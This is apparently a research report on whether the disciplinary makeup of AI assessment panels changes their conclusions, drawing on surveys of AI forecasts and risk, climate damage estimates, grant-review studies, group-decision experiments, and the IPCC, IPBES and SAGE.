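*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) is the best recent source for comparing experts by field. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, of whom 27 worked at AI companies and 25 on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average, so the answers are more considered than those in most surveys.

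Participants first forecast the American economy based on everything they expected to happen. They then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average.

These are the median forecasts of the two groups of experts:

| Forecast for the United States | Economists | AI experts |
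|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49, after rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050, after rapid progress | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment, 2050, after rapid progress | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050, after rapid progress | 45% | 40% |
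| Median household income, 2050, after rapid progress | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The groups agree about the next few years but differ when asked to imagine very capable AI in 2050. In that scenario, the AI experts expect more growth than the others do, but also more unemployment and a lower income for the typical household. A panel made up mostly of AI experts might therefore describe both larger gains and larger losses in its chapter on the economy.

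Even so, the differences between groups are small compared with the differences within them. For the rapid scenario in 2045–49, the economists' median low and high estimates were 1% and 7% growth, and the AI experts' were 2.3% and 9.3%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in economists' forecasts of 2030 GDP growth came from each economist's own uncertainty. About 16% came from disagreement among them about the economic results of the same AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress.

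That last comparison supports the UN Panel's view that economists mainly dispute how the labour market will absorb AI. It is not conclusive, because each scenario combines robots, research and office work, so two economists who accepted the "rapid" scenario could have been imagining different technologies. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because people departed from the scenarios in similar ways in their written explanations.

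The two groups differed more on a government job guarantee, which 14% of the economists and 35% of the AI experts supported. Their support for worker retraining and a universal basic income differed by no more than three percentage points. The panels are not supposed to recommend policies, but a member who favours a job guarantee may think the evidence on job losses deserves more space.

### Four kinds of expert, similar forecasts

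The Forecasting Research Institute, several of whose staff worked on the economics survey, also runs a regular panel of forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. For questions where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another, the institute compared each pair of groups. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference.

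Chance alone would produce about 20 false positives, since the test has a false positive rate of one in 20. The institute concludes that experts' fields do not explain their disagreement, contrary to the stereotype of sceptical economists and excited engineers. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement among experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

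Despite this result, an expert's field may still matter to how they rate AI risk. Most groups had only about 70 people, so a modest difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. More importantly, the questions were about progress and adoption. A computer scientist and an economist could both expect AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, the experts' median forecast, and still disagree about whether that is good or how prominently to report it to ministers. Surveys on climate damage have found wide gaps between economists and natural scientists, so experts from different fields do not always agree.

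Experts from different fields can also agree and still be wrong. In 2025, only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would have largely solved FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% on it by September. If the four groups made much the same forecast, replacing some computer scientists with economists would not have corrected it.

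### Estimates of disaster

Experts from different fields disagree more about whether AI will go disastrously wrong. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how this would affect humanity in the long run.

| Group | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance of such AI | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
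|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

The groups broadly agreed about when such AI would arrive, but people from the conferences thought a catastrophe two to four times as likely. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. But by their own account, the vast majority of people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work, so this isn't quite a difference between fields. That group differed from the others in its interest in general AI, and its members had just attended meetings on the subject, including one about its risks. Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted the conferences, so those respondents also knew who was running the survey.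 Response rates ranged from 65% for the general intelligence group to 10% for the Greek association.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 later compared the forecasts of specialists and generalists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Few changed their minds, even though there were prizes for persuasion. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

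AI experts and superforecasters disagree about AI risk much more than economists and AI experts disagree about growth, but it is hard to say why. AI experts know more about AI, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to become experts on its risks. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or so, which may make them too attached to the status quo when they think about 2100.

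Experts and superforecasters have since converged on broader questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and superforecasters gave 34%. The two groups also gave similar chances of even larger impacts. Both had raised their expectations since summer 2025, superforecasters by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both also think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. None of these questions is about extinction, on which the two groups may still disagree.

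### Familiarity and separate networks

Experts' familiarity with AI safety ideas may explain their views better than their field does. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about arguments for and against worrying about AI safety. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that could escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

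Many machine learning researchers may dismiss the risk because they haven't heard the arguments. It could also be that people who find the subject silly don't read about it, or that some people learn its vocabulary from a community that already believes the risk is serious. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Co-authorship also shows a divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analysed 6,442 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning and language technology. They compared work on AI safety, which is mostly about advanced systems and severe risks, with work on AI ethics, which is mostly about present harms such as bias. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

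If researchers paired up at random, half of collaborations would stay within one community if the two were the same size, and 62.5% would if one were three times as large as the other. The actual figure of 80% is higher, so the communities are separated, though not completely. A few people account for most of the connections between them, so it matters which computer scientists a panel includes.

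### What a different mix would do to one number

The economics survey can be used to estimate how much a panel's composition might change its headline figure. In a hypothetical panel forecasting annual American growth in 2045–49 after rapid AI progress, each member gives the median answer of their group, 5.3% for AI experts and 3.5% for economists, and the panel publishes the average.

- With 90% AI experts and 10% economists, the forecast is 0.9 × 5.3 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 5.12%.
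- With half of each, it is 0.5 × 5.3 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.4%.

Changing the mix of experts lowers the headline growth estimate by about 0.7 percentage points, from 5.12% to 4.4% a year. This adjustment is worth making because it raises the time the economy would take to double from about 14 years to about 16. But it is small compared with the range that a typical member of either group considers plausible, which is six or seven points wide.

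The same change of mix lowers the unemployment forecast for 2050 from 7.8% to 7% and raises the forecast for workers' share of output from 40.5% to 42.5%. The growth forecast up to 2029 doesn't change, because both groups predict 2.5%.

The choice of scenario matters more than the panel's membership. If the panel with 90% AI experts published its all-things-considered forecast for 2045–49, the figure would be 2.95%. Leading with the rapid scenario would raise it to 5.12%, an increase three times the effect of the change in membership. Even a balanced panel could therefore give ministers a very different impression depending on which scenario it put in the summary.

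A panel's composition has a larger relative effect on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most cited AI authors gave an average of 8%, and participants at a philosophy conference gave 18%. A panel with 90% from the first group and 10% from the second would average 9%, and an evenly split panel would average 13%. The survey is old, so neither figure deserves much weight, but a reader would probably notice the difference.

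### Why panels may not behave like surveys

Participation in these surveys is voluntary, and sometimes few people take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121 they could use. In the Delphi study, one in five of the people the researchers invited directly completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. People who are already worried about AI may be more willing to spend hours on the subject. Some groups are also small. A pilot by METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, compared eight AI forecasting experts with ten superforecasters, so one or two people changing their minds could shift the result.

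The groups also overlap. About a third of the economists in the growth survey were recruited because they study AI, and most of the rest because they study growth and technology, so they may think more like AI specialists than economists in general do. The "AI experts" were company staff and policy researchers, not the university computer scientists who fill most of the UN Panel's seats.

None of these surveys compares computer scientists with lawyers, sociologists, historians or doctors as separate groups, although these are among the experts critics most want on panels. Economists are the best-studied experts outside computer science, but they may also be the closest to computer scientists in how they think, since both are used to models and numerical forecasts.

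The wording of survey results can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of its expert panel would later say that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. An assessment panel that quoted the original sentence would have attributed to the experts a probability they hadn't given. The discussion below *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its text after readers pointed out the error.

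Finally, panel members reach conclusions together, whereas surveys combine private opinions. The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous so that famous participants don't sway the others, but everyone on the UN Panel knows which member has a Turing Award. Members who need a consensus may also leave out a number they disagree on. Surveys ask everyone the same questions, but an economist on a panel might contribute most by raising a question nobody else had thought of. Comparing the median answers of different fields would not detect that contribution.

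## Studies of how a panel's membership changes its judgements

Surveys of AI experts collect private opinions, so they can't show what would happen if a panel replaced some of its members. Research on other subjects comes closer. Surveys about climate change and nuclear waste directly compare scientists from different fields, and studies of grant committees and small discussion groups examine how people use their knowledge when they have to decide together. None of these studies is about a panel that writes a long report by consensus, and some apply to the AI panels better than others.

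### Climate damage and nuclear waste

The widest gap between fields comes from a very small survey. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 experts, including himself, about how much global warming would cost the world economy. They gave a best guess, a low guess and a high guess for three scenarios, two of which were a rise of 3°C by 2090 and a rise of 6°C by the same year. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, published the individual answers without names. Schneider, a climatologist, had been one of the 19. These are the average best guesses for the loss of world output:

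| Group | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage from 3°C of warming as the mainstream economists did. But their average of 13% comes from only two people, who said 21% and 5%. A third climate scientist refused to give a number. The gap between the two answers was larger than the gap between their average and the economists' average. The figure for environmental economists is no more reliable, since it seems to come from three people, who said 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%.

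*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), a hostile review of the economic research, puts the gap at thirtyfold. Nordhaus did write "one-30th", but the quoted passage is about the potential for a calamitous outcome, so he was probably comparing the chances of disaster rather than the best guesses.

The fields also disagreed about the question itself. The scientist who refused to answer marvelled that economists would turn "a single global number" for temperature into estimates of economic harm. One economist gave no value to the existence of species, saying "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Roughgarden and Schneider noticed that respondents who gave high estimates tended to expect more of the damage to fall outside the standard national accounts. So part of the gap between estimates came from disagreement about what counts as damage, which more climate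 data would not settle.

According to Roughgarden and Schneider, Nordhaus then combined the answers using a trimmed mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest estimates. This left out the natural sciences, because both natural scientists who had answered were among the three highest. For 3°C of warming, trimming lowers the average estimated loss from 3.6% to about 1.8%. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' estimates into Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, the best carbon tax was about six times as high as in the original.

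Trimming is a normal precaution against odd answers, and Nordhaus may not have intended this result. But when a field has few members and they hold unusual views, a rule that treats everyone alike can remove all of their answers. Consensus can also exclude their views if a panel keeps only the statements that everybody accepts. A plain average can hide disagreement between fields. The UN's climate panel used the 3.6% in its 2014 report, according to the hostile review, and nobody could tell from that number that the fields disagreed.

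*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) found a smaller gap in a much larger survey, emailed in 2016 to 6,833 people who had published highly cited work on climate change. Pindyck asked them how likely climate change was to cut world output in 50 years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and how far emissions growth had to fall to rule out a loss of 20% or more. He used the answers to calculate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. This was the value of the losses avoided by ruling out the extreme outcomes, divided by the tons of emissions the world would have to cut.

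| | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely loss of output in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss of output in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Social cost of carbon, average of individual estimates | $174 | $316 |
| One curve for the whole group, extremes least likely | $149 | $200 |
| One curve for the whole group, extremes more likely | $262 | $260 |
| One curve for the whole group, extremes most likely | $348 | $270 |

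The individual estimates come from 113 economists and 220 climate scientists, and the scientists' average is nearly twice the economists'. Pindyck then fitted one probability curve to each group's answers. The gap shrank with one type of curve, vanished with another and reversed with a third, although all three fitted the answers about equally well. Part of the reversal may come from the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today. The individual estimates use 3% for everyone, while the group estimates use each group's own average, which was lower for the economists and so raised their figure.

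Depending on the choice of curve, a panel could report from the same answers that climate scientists think carbon does more harm than economists think it does, or that they think it does less. The choice looks like a technicality, and probably few members of a mixed panel would feel qualified to dispute it.

The group estimates varied more with respondents' confidence than with their field. The answers of people who were at least moderately confident in their probabilities implied a social cost of carbon of $108 to $138, about half the figure for all respondents. Only about 9% of the people Pindyck contacted gave usable answers, and he warns that those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

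Economists also disagree with other economists. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. They estimated that 3°C of warming by 2090 would reduce output by about 10%, far more than the 1.5% estimated by Nordhaus's mainstream group. In a later survey (Institute for Policy Integrity 2021), 738 economists responded and widely agreed that aggressive targets for net-zero emissions by mid-century were likely to be worth their cost. Most of Nordhaus's economists worked on other subjects, so the difference doesn't prove that economists changed their minds. It does suggest that a panel's choice between a general economist and a specialist can matter as much as whether it has an economist at all.

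Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample that large, even fairly small differences can be. Whatever their field, scientists at universities saw more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories.

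Physicists know more about how waste is stored and life scientists know more about what radiation does to the body, so it is unclear which field was right. The survey also does not show that training caused the difference, since people who worry about the environment may be more likely to study biology. The cause might not matter for a panel's judgement, because a biologist would bring the same worries either way. But if training was not the cause, a short briefing on biology might not be able to replace a biologist.

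### Judging work close to one's own

Danielle Li, an economist, studied whether committee members with a stake in a subject bend decisions towards it, which surveys can't show. She looked at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists judge applications for medical research grants. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an early draft of the study, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them.

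An NIH committee has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary members, who attend when needed. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the permanent members have more influence. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Li then compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

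Suppose two permanent committee members have cited Ann's work and two temporary members have cited Ben's. If Ann and Ben are equally good scientists but Ann's chances are better, the likely reason is that the members who cited her have more say. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports the assumption that they are equally good, since applicants cited by permanent members and those cited by temporary members were statistically similar in quality.

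In the draft, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. Reviewers therefore favoured work like their own, but they were also better at judging quality in their own area. Li measured quality by the citations that the proposed research later received. She could do this even for many rejected applications because scientists often publish the work anyway. If the committees had treated close applicants as strangers, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

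The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), reaches the similar but cautious conclusion that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. Li also warned there that a clubby field may put off newcomers, a harm that citations to funded projects would not capture.

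Li's draft includes a small model of how a committee should treat advice from a reviewer with a personal stake. The committee wants to fund an application only if its quality is above some level, say 10. A neutral reviewer recommends applications that seem better than 10, while a reviewer who gets a personal benefit worth 2 from seeing their own area funded recommends those that seem better than 8.

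For example, five applications in the reviewer's area might have qualities of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. A reviewer with a bias of 2 would recommend the last three, which average 12, so the committee should follow the advice even though one of the three is below the bar. A reviewer with a bias of 8 would recommend all five, which average 9, so the committee would learn nothing from the recommendation and should ignore it.

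Similarly, when a panel's only economist says that the economics chapter needs more space, the other members can't easily tell whether the evidence is strong or whether economists always say this. If they suspect a large bias, they may disregard a good argument, and the suspicion is harder to dispel without a second economist who could disagree.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned reviewers to proposals in a real grant competition at a university, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, which is almost the opposite of favouritism. They also gave lower scores to very novel proposals.

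The two studies measure closeness differently. Li's reviewers had cited the applicant, so they knew and presumably respected that person's work. Boudreau and colleagues measured how much a proposal's subject overlapped with the reviewer's own publications, and reviewers did not see the applicants' names. A reviewer might be hard on a paper in their own speciality and still want the speciality, and the people they admire in it, to do well.

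The settings also differ. NIH committee members discuss the stronger applications before voting, so an influential member can argue for one. The reviewers in the randomised competition worked alone, so they could not persuade one another. Random assignment makes the second study better evidence of cause and effect, but Li's committees are more like a real panel.

Both results suggest that it would be a mistake for AI panels to remove machine learning researchers from the chapters on machine learning. These researchers are probably the most likely to notice a weak benchmark or an exaggerated result, though they may also be the most likely to overestimate how much space their subject deserves.

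Neither study's findings carry over very well to how a panel allocates space. Grant reviewers compare similar projects using fixed criteria, whereas a panel has to weigh job losses against biological weapons. Li could use citations as a rough measure of who was right, but nothing comparable exists for a chapter outline. Both studies are also about closeness within biomedicine. Two biologists have much more in common than a computer scientist and a lawyer, so on a mixed panel favouritism between disciplines could be stronger, or members could defer to each other on unfamiliar subjects.

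### Information that only one member has

Even if nobody on a panel is biased, what one member knows can fail to reach the others. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile experiments, which Stasser and Titus introduced in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president and asked each group to choose one. In some groups every student read all the information, while in others each student read only part of it, though the group together had all of it.

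For example, a panel of three might have to decide whether fraud or job losses should lead a summary. There are four solid findings about fraud and six about job losses, and for simplicity each counts equally. All three members know the four findings about fraud. Each also knows a different two of the findings about job losses.

Every member therefore arrives with four reasons to lead with fraud and two to lead with job losses. If they start by comparing opinions, they will all agree, and the meeting could end there. They will see that there are six reasons to lead with job losses and only four to lead with fraud only if they share all their findings.

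In the 1985 experiment, more than three quarters of the groups with full information chose the best candidate, but fewer than a third did when the same facts were split among the members. Discussion did little to help, because students mostly talked about what they already all knew. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

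Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Stasser and Titus later proposed that if each member who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n members know it, then the probability that somebody mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On the UN Panel, 31 of the 40 members work in computing fields, seven of them as hybrid researchers, and one is an economist. If p is 10%, the chance that a fact comes up is:

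- 96% if all 31 computing members know it
- 52% if only the seven hybrid researchers know it
- 19% if two economists know it
- 10% if one economist knows it

Adding a second economist would nearly double the chance that a fact from economics comes up, while a 32nd computing member would add less than half a percentage point to the chance for a fact that all the computing members know. This is the best argument for disciplinary balance in any of these studies, because it holds even if nobody is prejudiced or neglects other subjects. It also shows why counting the members from each discipline can mislead. A panel can have a lawyer but nobody who knows liability law, and then nobody will raise a point that depends on it, however well the meeting goes.

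The assumption that everyone is equally likely to speak is doubtful, though. A labour economist who knows that nobody else has read the studies of Danish workers has a good reason to mention them. If p is 80% for that person, the formula gives 80%. Stewart and Stasser tested something like this in *Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling* (1995). Groups discussed more of the information that only one member had when everyone knew who was the expert on what. The UN Panel probably had some of this advantage, because its members chose working groups that suited their expertise.

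After someone raises a fact, the rest of the panel still has to take it seriously. Wittenbaum and colleagues found in *Mutual Enhancement* (1999) that people rate each other as more capable when they talk about things they both know. On a panel with 30 computer scientists, an economist who mentions an unfamiliar result about wages would get less approval than a computer scientist who mentions a familiar result about language models, and may decide not to mention the next such result.

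Status also affects how readily experts change their judgements. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had 247 faculty members at seven US medical schools review research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to other reviewers. The most highly cited reviewers were less likely than others to change their scores, and women were more likely to do so than men. If eminent people change their views less in a discussion, the group's judgement will tend to end up closer to their initial views. On both AI panels, many of the most eminent members are computer scientists. However, the reviewers in the experiment saw only numbers, and a good argument from a colleague might have led the eminent ones to change their scores more.

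Hidden profile experiments differ from the work of a panel in ways that mostly favour the panel. Students have perhaps half an hour and must rely on memory, whereas panel members have months and can look things up. A sentence in a shared draft stays there until somebody removes it, so 30 people don't have to remember it. Drafts of the Report also go to outside economists and psychologists, so more people could notice a missing fact.

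However, the experiments have a correct answer that somebody with all the facts can usually see, whereas a panel choosing what to put in a summary has none. Space is also limited, so a finding that survived the discussion could still lose its place to one that more members recognised.

In these experiments, the facts on each member's sheet are true. On a real panel, a lone specialist may be wrong, and nobody else may be able to check what they say. This may help to explain the slips in the UN Panel's economics. It is also a reason to want two members from a field even where one is enough to get the field mentioned.

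## What climate, biodiversity and pandemic panels show

Experiments can show how a group loses track of what its members know, but not what happens when a real panel tries to become more balanced. Panels on other subjects have a longer record than those on AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has done the same for biodiversity since 2012. In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Critics have accused all three of relying too heavily on a few fields.

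### Climate change

The IPCC has separate working groups for the physical science of the climate, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. Each group has its own authors and writes its own volume, so physicists can't crowd out energy policy researchers just by outnumbering them.

This arrangement did not produce an even mix of sources. Bjurström and Polk (2011), in *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, analysed the works cited in the IPCC's 2001 third report. Natural science dominated the references, and economics dominated the social science among them. The weight of natural science is not very surprising, since one of the three volumes is about physics and chemistry. The weight of economics is harder to explain, because political scientists, sociologists and geographers also study how people respond to a changing climate. Relying heavily on economics could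 affect the conclusions, since economists and natural scientists gave different estimates of climate damage in Nordhaus's survey and in some versions of Pindyck's.

One type of economic research, integrated assessment modelling, is especially prominent in the IPCC's reports. These models link a simplified economy to a simplified climate, for example to find the cheapest way of keeping warming below a limit. *Climate-economic models overrepresented in policy assessments* (2025), a summary published by the German university FAU, describes a study that traced the sources of every statement about climate policy in the IPCC's reports since 1990. The reports cited these models at least 10 times as often as the models' share of research on climate policy would suggest, and the summaries for policymakers cited them 20 times as often.

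A reasonable defence of this is that a panel telling governments which emissions paths are compatible with 2°C of warming needs models that calculate such paths, and most papers on climate policy don't calculate them. But that doesn't explain why the models' advantage doubles between the reports and the summaries. Perhaps a number fits into a short summary more easily than a case study of why a carbon tax failed. If so, AI panels should expect something similar, because productivity forecasts and benchmark scores are also easy to summarize. Appointing more social scientists might not change that.

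The IPCC's authors may have more in common than their nationalities suggest. Corbera, Calvet Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, used CVs to map the training and co-authors of the people who wrote the 2014 volume on limiting climate change. More of them had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, although they officially represented a wider range of countries, according to Corbera's *Who writes international climate change reports?* The team concluded that recruiting from more regions may add fewer new viewpoints than people had thought. Similarly, a mix of disciplines on the Report's writing team could add fewer new viewpoints if its members share employers.

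*Whose Views?*, an article by a co-author of the study published by the Canadian research centre CIPS, explains that the debate about who writes IPCC reports has been mostly about regions and disciplines. Official figures cover regions much better than disciplines. When the IPCC announced 278 experts for its next volume on limiting climate change, it reported how many were from developing countries and economies in transition (41%), were women (29%) and were new to the IPCC (47%), but not their fields. The climate news site Carbon Brief analysed all 721 authors in that round of reports by nationality, gender and institution. None of these figures show whether economists or natural scientists have become more or less dominant since 2001.

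### Biodiversity

IPBES has a written rule on disciplinary balance, which makes it the best of the three for testing whether such rules work. The 25 members of its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel oversee the science and choose the authors of IPBES reports. According to IPBES's *Note on the nomination and selection process* (2025), each of five UN regions nominates five members, "taking into account disciplinary and gender balances", but the rule sets no minimum for any field. The member governments then elect the members.

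*IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise* (Montana and Borie, 2015) classified the first two panels by members' most recent university training. The figure for the panel that served until early 2026 comes from an external review of IPBES, *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025).

| Expert panel | Members from outside the natural sciences | Share of 25 |
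|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Two economists, two social scientists | 16% |
| 2015 | Two economists, four social scientists | 24% |
| 2025 | One | 4% |

The share rose and then fell well below where it had started. Differences in counting may explain some of the fall. Stott and colleagues don't explain how they classified members, and IPBES lists sociology first among Rovshan Abbasov's areas of expertise and environmental economics first among Özden Görücü's. For two other members, it lists environmental ethics or political science further down. Counting all four would bring the share back to its 2013 level of 16%, but that is a generous reading.

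Nine of the UN Panel's 40 members (22.5%) come from outside computing. That is close to the 24% of IPBES's panel who came from outside the natural sciences in 2015, its most balanced year. But the comparison makes the UN Panel look more balanced than it is, because the natural sciences, which range from botany to marine biology, are a much broader group than computing.

One weakness of the IPBES rule is that nobody is responsible for the panel as a whole, so each region can leave it to the others to choose social scientists. In 2015, all six economists and social scientists came from the two mainly European groups of countries, while Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America chose only natural scientists. IPBES now encourages the regions to draw up shortlists and consult each other before the election, but some region would still have to give up a preferred ecologist to balance the panel. Only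 governments can propose candidates, so a scholar also needs contacts in a government that sees them as an expert on biodiversity.

The larger groups that write IPBES reports had a similar shortage, although organisations as well as governments can nominate people for them. Timpte, Montana and colleagues (2018), in *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment*, compared the nominees with the people selected in two calls in 2014:

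| Field | First call: nominated | First call: selected | Second call: nominated | Second call: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 65% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| Economics | 12% | 14% | 7% | 9% |
| Social sciences | 10% | 15% | 4% | 4% |

The figures for the first call are less reliable because they cover fewer than half of the people involved. In the second call, about 102 of the 635 nominees came from outside the natural sciences. The selectors chose about 31 of them (30%), compared with 23% of the natural scientists. They slightly favoured other fields, but had few nominees from those fields to choose from. To fill half of the 153 places with people from other fields, they would have had to accept three out of four of those nominees, whatever their quality, and only one in seven of the natural scientists.

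Most reports of the shortage's effects come from social scientists. IPBES's 2021 *Report on progress in piloting a community of practice* summarizes two meetings held in 2020. Participants said that the assessments finished by 2019 largely lacked explicit discussion of power and ethics, even where they presented policy options. The participants wanted a larger role for their own fields, so they weren't neutral judges. They also acknowledged that social scientists had already contributed a lot. For example, social scientists helped IPBES replace the term "ecosystem services" with "nature's contributions to people", under which food counts as a cultural good as well as a material one.

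IPBES tried several remedies. When IPBES (2017) asked governments to propose new members for its expert panel, it reminded them that the panel had to be balanced by region, gender and discipline. In 2016, it introduced a formal procedure for filling gaps in author teams. After the first round of selection, the expert panel tells governments and organisations what expertise is missing and asks them for more names.

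By 2022, 334 experts had joined through this procedure, in addition to 1,480 from the original nominations. These 334 were 18% of the total. IPBES's *Review of the nomination and selection processes* (2022) gives 23%, but that is 334 as a share of 1,480. Some of them filled gaps in region or gender, and the review does not show how many were social scientists. The secretariat had not kept systematic records of experts' disciplines, although IPBES had had its rule on disciplinary balance for nine years.

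Selection also depends partly on whom the selectors know, since members of the expert panel and the leaders of an assessment can suggest names themselves. A panel of almost all natural scientists probably knows fewer sociologists than a more mixed panel would. In 2020, IPBES tried to widen these contacts by starting a network for the social sciences and humanities. The network's first workshop had 12 participants, and the seminar that followed had 14.

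In its 2021 report, IPBES found that nominations had improved but that the shortage of experts from the social sciences and humanities, present when the first panel took office in 2013, continued. It suggested that the officials who nominate experts often have closer ties to natural scientists, and that the cost of taking part deters some people. In the 2025 survey by Stott and colleagues, 89% of respondents agreed that IPBES was scientifically independent and credible, but fewer than 60% were satisfied with how it included the social sciences and humanities. Governments elected a new expert panel in February 2026 and asked for a costed plan for carrying out the review's recommendations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). They will consider the plan in the second half of 2027.

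IPBES represented the social sciences much better in its assessment of how people value nature, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Makinen Rostedt and colleagues (2023) call this representation unprecedented compared with earlier assessments. The subject probably helped, because philosophers and anthropologists could see why IPBES needed them.

Makinen Rostedt and colleagues also surveyed 94 experts at the assessment's first meeting about what they counted as valid knowledge. Most were pragmatists or thought that research gives an imperfect picture of an objective reality. Fewer thought that knowledge depends on the observer's perspective or that research should aim to change society. Even a team with many social scientists can therefore have fairly conventional views about evidence. That may disappoint people who wanted more variety, but it presumably made agreeing on a text easier.

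An assessment also depends on what research exists. *Knowing and Unknowing Transformative Change* (2026) explains that IPBES's assessment of how societies could change to protect nature, finished in 2024, relied heavily on natural science literature because that was most of what was available.

### Pandemic advice in Britain

SAGE is a temporary group that the government's chief scientific adviser brings together in an emergency. During the pandemic, one of its subgroups modelled the spread of infection and another advised on how people would behave. Economic analysis stayed mostly in the Treasury. Critics complained that epidemic models had too much influence because they gave ministers clear forecasts of infections and deaths, while nobody presented the economic and social harms of lockdowns with the same authority. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, later said that ministers had given scientists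 too much power and had not discussed the trade-offs openly.

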